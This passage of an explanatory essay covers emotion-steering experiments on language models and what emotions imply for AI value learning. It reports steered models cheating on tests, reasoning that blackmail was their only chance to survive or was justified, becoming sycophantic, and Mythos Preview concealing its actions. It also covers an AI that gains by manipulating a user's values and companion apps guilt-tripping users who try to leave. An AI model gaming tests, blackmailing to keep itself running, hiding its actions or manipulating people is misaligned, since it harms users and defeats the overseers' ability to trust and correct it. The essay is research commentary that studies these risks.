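It is less clear whether steering changed the model's goals. In the coding tasks, the goal was to pass the tests with or without steering, and desperation made the model more willing to use dishonest means. The rates also fit the interpretation that desperation made the model give more weight to passing relative to honesty.

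The model's written reasoning also supports both explanations. When steered towards desperation, it wrote that a threat was its only chance to survive, which is a forecast. When steered away from nervousness, it argued that blackmail was ethically justified, which is a value judgment. But written reasoning can leave out what caused a choice. On the adding task, steering towards "desperate" increased cheating with no visible sign of desperation in the text, although subtracting "calm" did produce capital letters and talk of cheating.

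The researchers also tested sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic, although adding "calm" also made it less likely to cheat. Subtracting these concepts made it harsher. In one test, a user believed that their paintings predicted the future. Without steering, the model politely suggested coincidence and proposed a way to test the belief. With more "loving", it encouraged the user to see the paintings as a gift. With less "calm", it told the user in capitals to see a psychiatrist immediately.

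### Emotions or situations?

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, questions whether these vectors represent emotions. People use emotional language to describe situations, so a vector built from stories about desperation might represent having few options left. On this view, the situation drives the behaviour, and steering with an emotion vector works because the emotion and the situation usually occur together.

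In Anthropic's tests of a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, adding positive emotion vectors made the model take more destructive actions, while adding negative ones restrained it. Yet activation of the negative "desperate" vector rose before the model cheated on impossible tasks. A vector for the personality trait "perfectionist" had the same restraining effect as one for "paranoia". Peiris thinks both vectors made the model treat its situation as calling for care.

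The mixed effects of negative emotions aren't much of a problem for the emotional interpretation, since fear and desperation can also push people in different directions. The result for "perfectionist" is a bigger problem, because it suggests that vectors for other concepts may be able to do everything emotion vectors do. Sofroniew's team doesn't claim that emotion concepts have a special status in the model.

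The two interpretations are also closer than they seem. In appraisal theories, an emotion such as desperation depends on a judgment of one's situation, for example that no good options are left. The disagreement still has practical consequences. Mythos Preview sometimes concealed what it had done, and Peiris proposes checking whether emotion vectors were active in those episodes. If they weren't, monitoring for desperation would miss some of the behaviour that matters most.

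Researchers could run a similar test on preferences by steering with concepts such as "worthwhile" or "important" and checking whether the ranking changed as much as it did with "blissful". If it did, the model would seem to depend on evaluation in general, with emotion as one way of expressing it.

### Other models and other tasks

The vectors are arranged similarly in models other than Claude. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) repeated the extraction in two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. The main direction matched human ratings of valence at up to 0.76 in the first and 0.83 in the second. The match with arousal never exceeded 0.45 and depended heavily on which model had written the stories. They did not steer the models, so their results don't show whether the vectors affect behaviour.

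The link between pleasant emotions and preference has held up less well. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, which reports the model's testing, describes an experiment with 3,600 tasks, most based on everyday requests. Four Claude models were given pairs of tasks and told to complete the one they preferred. In all four, preference correlated with higher arousal (0.35 to 0.43), but its correlation with valence ranged from −0.14 to 0.22. Mythos Preview's preferred tasks activated "awestruck" and "amazed", while "enraged" was one of the best predictors of preference in Claude Opus 4.6.

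In the test of Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, preference correlated with pleasant emotions and, if anything, with low arousal. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because the later one measured the vectors just before the model replied instead of on the words describing the activity. The choice of activities may also matter, since the 64 activities included helping with terrorism and fraud, and the contrast between these and harmless activities could account for much of the correlation with valence. The correlation looks weaker among the harmless activities. For example, the "blissful" vector was more active for working on something boring than for being trusted with something important, though the model much preferred the latter.

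The correlations also depend on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked Mythos Preview which task would be most *helpful*, its choices correlated most positively with the "desperate" vector. This is probably because the tasks where help matters most involve people in trouble, and it fits the idea that the vectors partly track situations.

Stated preferences may also be unreliable. The system card includes an assessment by Eleos AI Research, which studies the welfare of AI systems. Eleos found that Mythos Preview's stated preferences among harmless tasks only weakly predicted which ones it would choose to do. It tended to say it preferred creative and complex tasks, but did not choose them over concrete and simple ones. If Sonnet 4.5 is similar, its 4,032 answers may be a poor guide to what it would choose to do.

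### Fearful models and gambles

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested whether emotions affect models' choices the way psychologists say they affect people's. They worked mainly with Qwen3-4B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They gave it emotions either through the prompt, for example by telling it to play someone who was afraid, or through activation steering.

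They offered the model gambles with stated odds and fitted its choices to a formula. In simplified form:

worth of a gamble = weight given to the odds × prize^ρ

worth of a sure sum = sum^ρ

An agent that maximises expected winnings has a ρ of 1 and takes the odds at face value. Offered $5 for certain or a 10% chance of $100, it takes the gamble, because 0.1 × 100 = 10. If fear lowers ρ to 0.7, the gamble is worth 0.1 × 100^0.7 = 2.5 and the certain $5 is worth 5^0.7 = 3.1, so the agent takes the $5. It also takes the $5 if ρ stays at 1 but fear makes it treat a 10% chance as if it were 4%, though in that case the value it places on money hasn't changed.

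Without any added emotion, Qwen3-4B nearly always chose the option with the higher expected winnings. Fear lowered ρ and distorted how the model weighted the odds. When the fear came from the prompt, the model refused almost every gamble, however good. When it came from steering, the effect was milder, and the model still accepted gambles that paid enough. An angry prompt made the model accept some bad gambles.

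Prompting and steering also produced different reasoning. After a fearful prompt, the model reasoned that the user wanted it to show fear and that it should therefore avoid gambling. After steering, it wrote as though it were frightened. The response to the prompt looks more like following an instruction than a change in what the model valued.

Tak and colleagues consider the effects of steering more human-like than those of prompting. For example, steering towards sadness made the model more willing to bet on unknown odds, as one experiment had found in people, while a sad prompt made it slightly less willing. But their standard for human behaviour comes from a literature that may exaggerate the effects of mood. The experiment on 7,000 people detected no effect of mood on risky choices. People often write that fear makes them play safe, so a model trained on human writing may have learned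 what people believe about fear rather than how it affects them.

### How far the parallel with people goes

The steering experiments are evidence that something like the first and third claims of the hypothesis holds in at least one language model. The model's rankings depend partly on its emotion representations, and changing those representations changes the rankings. Citalopram also changed the price people put on an electric shock, but the drug affects many processes in the brain, whereas steering adds one known direction to a model's activity.

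The evolutionary claim, that a person's chain of reasons may end in an inherited drive, has no counterpart in language models. Sofroniew and colleagues compared a model before and after its training as an assistant. Its preferences and patterns of emotion activity changed little, except that the trained model ranked harmful tasks lower. Most of the model's preferences therefore seem to come from human text, with developers adjusting the rest through what they rewarded.

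Barrett's theory that people learn their emotion concepts from others is a closer comparison. But in her account, people use those concepts to interpret sensations from their bodies, and a language model has no body.

The vectors also don't represent a lasting mood. They mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, and the model uses the same vectors for the assistant, the user and characters in a story. Sofroniew's team searched for a signal that would persist throughout a conversation, as sadness might in a person, and found nothing convincing. Nothing in these experiments closely resembles a depression that lasts for months. The model may instead reconstruct the emotional context from earlier text when needed.

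These results don't show that the model feels anything. Anthropic uses "functional emotions" to mean patterns of behaviour that resemble those of an emotional person, and leaves open whether any experience goes with them. Asking the model wouldn't settle this, because its answer depends on the representation whose meaning is in question. When the researchers added the "happy" vector, the model said it felt content.

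SM, the woman without an amygdala, could talk about avoiding snakes, but that wasn't enough to make her cautious. Sonnet 4.5 learned about fear and desperation only from text, but steering those concepts changed its behavior.

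## What does this mean for an AI that has to learn human values?

Language models learn a lot about human values from text, but an assistant that acts for one person has to find out what that person values. Value learning means building an AI that infers what people value and acts on it. Its best-known method is inverse reinforcement learning, in which the AI infers from a person's actions which rewards they are pursuing.

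To learn human values from behaviour, an AI has to assume something about how the two are related, usually that people act fairly effectively to get what they want. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (De Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have picked up the wrong can. An AI that already knows he hates anchovies can conclude that he made a mistake.

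Researchers also usually assume that the ranking behind a person's choices stays the same. But the woman choosing between a business and a safe job ranks the business higher when she is calm and the job higher when she is afraid. Her beliefs about them never change, so there is no mistake to correct. Suppose an AI watches her make similar choices on a hundred days, and she is afraid on half of them. If it assumes one ranking plus some random error, it will see fifty choices each way and conclude that she hardly cares, though she had a clear preference every day. If it takes her fear into account, it will learn two accurate rankings. Watching her for longer will make both more precise, but the AI still won't know which one to follow when she asks it to accept the job on her behalf.

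### Values as concepts that carry feeling

Sotala thinks the problem starts with the concept of a preference. Economists define preferences by what people choose, which lets them ignore people's reasons. He has four objections to defining human values this way.

One complaint about defining values by choices is that the definition can't represent inner conflict. In one experiment, children could point to a tray with five treats or a tray with two, and received the tray they had *not* pointed to. Three-year-olds often pointed to the five treats even though they understood the rule, so they got two. Judged by their choices, they preferred fewer treats. Another complaint is that choices leave out a person's experience, including whether they like what they want. The definition also doesn't explain how values change.

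His last complaint is that a record of preferences doesn't show how to apply old values to new situations. American law traditionally gave landowners everything above their land to an indefinite height. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Landowners lost little that they cared about, but nobody could have worked that out without knowing why people valued owning land.

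Sotala proposes that values are concepts a person has come to associate with reward, and that these concepts carry positive or negative affect. This affect serves at least partly as the brain's value function, and it spreads from one thing to whatever leads to it. Someone who is afraid of snakes may turn down a trip to the zoo, then become anxious about any occasion where a friend might suggest one. The affect also depends on the person's state, so his theory would predict the woman's two rankings.

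He proposes that an AI give more weight to liking than to wanting, because wanting something without liking it seems closer to a compulsion than to a value. He calls this a preliminary conjecture. This weighting would help an AI understand the values of a man who craves a drug he no longer enjoys, but not those of Parkinson's patients who enjoy the gambling their medication drives them to.

An AI built on this proposal would first learn what a person finds rewarding, then map the person's concepts and the affect attached to each. It would use this map to rank outcomes. For an unfamiliar situation, it would estimate how much reward the person would get from living in it and how they would then come to value it. It would settle conflicts between values by predicting how the person would reason about them.

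The danger is that someone kept on heroin might get plenty of reward and come to value heroin. Sotala therefore wants the AI to judge its actions by the person's existing values, so that it can't rewrite someone's brain without their approval. This is a sensible safeguard, but if the affect behind those values varies with the person's state, the woman might approve of a plan one day and forbid it the next. Sotala also concedes that his framework doesn't fully explain why people act against their higher-order desires, such as an addict's desire to stop wanting a drug.

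Worley makes a more formal proposal in *Values, Valence, and Alignment*. Carruthers thinks that valence represents value, but Worley thinks the brain constructs value by combining many valence signals:

value of a situation to a person = combination of the valence signals the person's brain produces on perceiving it

Worley then defines alignment by comparing the person's ranking of situations with the AI's. This approach is attractive because researchers could in principle measure valence, which would turn a philosophical problem into one for neuroscience. But Worley acknowledges that the model describes values at a single moment and doesn't identify a person's best or ideal values. Even a perfect brain scanner would therefore give the woman's AI two rankings without identifying the better one.

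### Predicting values a person has never shown

De Font-Reaulx values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had an occasion to show it. An AI that learned only from his behaviour would miss this value, and it would miss people's values about new technologies and unprecedented disasters too. He argues that an AI could infer many of them from other values, because people value most things for what they lead to:

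value of an outcome = its value in itself + the value of the difference it makes to other outcomes

In his example, Miriam gets vaccinated against flu. If avoiding flu is worth 50 to her, and she believes the vaccine lowers her chance of catching it from 10% to 4%, then being vaccinated is worth 0.06 × 50 = 3. An AI using inverse reinforcement learning might conclude that she finds vaccination itself rewarding. An AI that knew her reason could predict that she would lose interest in the vaccine if she became immune.

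This structure could make emotional changes easier to learn. If fear makes avoiding flu twice as important to Miriam, the vaccine's value doubles to 6, and washing her hands becomes more valuable too. The AI could learn a few changes to her basic values instead of a new list of values for every mood. It would still need a rule for choosing between the values Miriam has when frightened and those she has when calm, and its predictions would fail for things people still value after the original reason is gone.

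### Which state should count?

An AI that followed only the ranking of goals a person has when calm could misjudge what that person values. A widow might ask her AI, a week after her husband's death, to give away everything he owned. Waiting seems wise, since she may soon want some of it back, but an AI that counted only her calm judgments would have to disregard her grief, which reflects how much she has lost. Calm can also come from a sedative or an injury. Some of the patients with damaged basal ganglia sat for hours doing nothing, apparently untroubled, and few people would want an AI to infer those patients' values from that state.

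An AI could instead follow what the person would want if they knew the facts. De Font-Reaulx raises the case of a man who smokes only because he wrongly believes it will hardly affect his health. For him, the informed ranking is clearly better. But another smoker may know the risks and still crave a cigarette, so more facts wouldn't change his ranking. Depression falls in between. Some depressed people value their goals as much as anyone but are too pessimistic about reaching them, and accurate information might help them. Others would need to know what it is like to enjoy things again. If people resemble the rats that had to taste a drink in a new bodily state, they may not be able to learn this until they start to recover.

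Averaging over states avoids having to pick one. If the woman is afraid half the time, her average weight on security is 1.25, just above the 1.2 at which she switches to the job. If she is afraid less than 40% of the time, the average favours the business. A run of frightening news could therefore change which career the average favours. The problem is worse with addiction. If a man wants a drug with a strength of 50 on one day in ten, and wants to stay off it with a strength of 4 on the other nine, the craving outweighs the wish to stay off by 50 to 36, so the AI buys the drug. The sum also assumes that desires in different states can be measured in a common unit, and nobody has such a unit.

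An AI that goes by what a person endorses on reflection handles addiction much better, because many addicts want to be rid of the craving. Similarly, many Parkinson's patients disown the goals that their medication gave them. Treated depression is harder, because a depressed man may conclude after long thought that he deserves no better and that his AI should stop suggesting doctors, then be appalled by that conclusion once he is treated. He reflected both times, and his mood may have shaped both conclusions.

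### Does reflection give an independent standard?

Byrnes argues in *Valence & Normativity* that reflection can't be independent of a person's feelings. He says every thought involved in reflection has a valence, even a thought about how to think, such as "I should trust my gut more". Once someone likes a way of thinking, it affects every later step. A person who reflects could reach different conclusions depending on where they started, or go round in circles, whereas in mathematics the axioms fix what can be proved, whatever order the mathematician works in.

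Byrnes also gives a reason to be wary of the values people profess. When a smoker announces that he will quit, he is choosing what to say, and at that moment he pictures how it will make him look more vividly than the cigarettes he will miss. So even sincere people tend to profess values that sound admirable.

If Byrnes is right, the man's reflections before and after treatment both depend on valence, so more reflection can't give him a neutral way to choose between them. Byrnes therefore worries that there may be no well-defined answer under coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.

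The best reply is that reflection can be better than a craving even if it also depends on feeling. People check what they see by looking again from another angle, though they use the same eyes. A smoker who reflects considers his children, his health and his self-respect, while the craving is mostly about the cigarette. An AI could also test how much the starting point matters by predicting whether a person would reach the same verdict in several moods and after considering the arguments in different orders. Many smokers probably would reach the same verdict. Byrnes himself holds that people still have to make decisions with whatever motivations they have, even if no true morality exists. But the reply works only where the verdicts agree. The depressed man's verdicts may differ from mood to mood, and then someone has to decide which mood to trust.

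### An AI that can change the values it serves

An AI that talks to someone every day can affect the person's emotional state. In the example of the business and the job, the woman's best option scores 11.6 when she is calm and 14.1 when she is afraid. An AI that tried to maximise her score would do better by frightening her and then finding her a safe job. (The two scores aren't really comparable, but an AI that assumes a single scale would treat them as if they were.)

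*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this problem. Standard reinforcement learning assumes a fixed reward function. In the paper's model, the reward function depends on a person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the AI's actions can change that state. The same event can then have different scores depending on the person's state, and the mathematics doesn't determine which score the AI should use.

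In their example, Bob doesn't want his AI to show him conspiracy theories, and he scores the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, so he scores each later one at +100. His scores add up to 0 after two theories and +100 after three. If doing nothing scores 0, an AI that adds up the scores Bob gives at each step and maximises the total will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

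The researchers also proved a more general result for simple cases in which the AI can change a person once and irreversibly. If the changed person's average reward would be higher than any the AI could achieve without the change, then an AI that plans far enough ahead will always make the change. Planning less far ahead prevents some manipulation but encourages other kinds, such as clickbait, which brings immediate reward but reduces trust later.

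Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for whose evaluation should count, and found a serious weakness in each:

| Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The AI gains from making the person easier to satisfy |
| The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person at the start | The AI may lock in values the person would have outgrown |
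| The person as they would have become without the AI | The AI can't help the person do better than that |
| The person at each moment, with any influence on their values forbidden | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person right now, ignoring the future | The AI is less capable and may still manipulate |
| One privileged version of the person | Someone has to choose the version |
| Every version the person could become | Often only doing nothing is acceptable to all |

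The calm, informed and reflective rules all favor one version of the person. Treated depression resembles another of the paper's examples, in which a therapy chatbot learns the values of a user, Charlie, at the start. If Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought then, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would later have questioned them.

An AI that privileges one version of a person still has an incentive to change them. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that helped him become a poet would turn him into someone who no longer wanted to be one.

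### What chatbots already do to people's feelings

These incentives matter in practice because personalised assistants take a user's currently inferred preferences as their target, as *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out. The best evidence on how chatbots change what people want comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues' *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a chatbot made warmer or colder by activation steering. The participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

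In the first session, people rated the warm, relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Users of the warm versions felt sadder when conversations ended, and by the end of the month their interest in future AI companionship was about 6 points higher. Their emotional and social health was no better. Across the experiment, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the warm versions caused this in one extra person for every 23 users.

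An AI that learned only from people's demand for companionship would conclude that they valued it more and more. An AI that put liking above wanting, as Sotala prefers, would have had an earlier warning. But the researchers measured wanting mainly by sadness at parting, which isn't necessarily craving and rose mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot.

Flattery can also affect how people treat one another. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes a live experiment in which a sycophantic AI made people more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair a conflict. They also rated its answers more highly and were more likely to say they would use it again. A company that trained its AI on such ratings would therefore reward the flattery.

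*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for changes in values directly, in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. In fewer than one conversation in a thousand, users handed their moral judgment over to the AI almost entirely. The four researchers, two of them from Anthropic, detected no case in which this had distorted someone's values. However, they relied on signs such as expressions of regret, and a person whose values had shifted might not regret the change. In separate feedback data, conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting users' beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than usual.

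Some companion apps play on users' emotions when they try to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) sorted manipulative replies to goodbyes into six types, including suggestions that leaving would hurt the chatbot. An AI wrote the users' side of those conversations, so they show how the apps behave but not how people respond. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) describes a study of 334 Reddit posts by people who thought they were, or might be, addicted. One poster kept deleting an app and downloading it again. These people chose to write about their problem, so their posts can't show how common it is. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, describes a review of 12 studies that did not find proof of true attachment or of a distinct behavioural addiction.

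An assistant can affect people's feelings even when they use it mainly for work. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely and spent more time with other people, partly because they asked people for help instead of AI. The study doesn't show whether they also came to value company more.

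### Acting when a person's states disagree

The most cautious of the eight rules lets the AI act only if every version of the person would find the result at least as good as having no AI. The woman's AI could compare the business and the job, or ask the employer for more time, since she would probably welcome both whether calm or afraid, but it could not accept the job for her. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that such an AI would often do nothing. They think influence on people's preferences is unavoidable and often good, and they want designers to set limits on it.

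One of Kanwal and Tran's limits uses reflective endorsement. When the person looks back at the end, their dissatisfaction with what happened must not exceed a set level. On its own, this would permit an AI to make someone content with anything, so Kanwal and Tran combine it with other limits, including one on manipulation. Their proposal is a sketch, and engineers would still have to find ways to measure dissatisfaction and manipulation.

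The woman's AI could also ask her when she is calm how to handle decisions she makes when she is afraid, and vice versa. If she says both times to wait a week before doing anything irreversible, the AI has a rule she accepts in both states. If she says both times to ignore what she decides in the other state, it has no such rule, and the employer may still want an answer by Friday.
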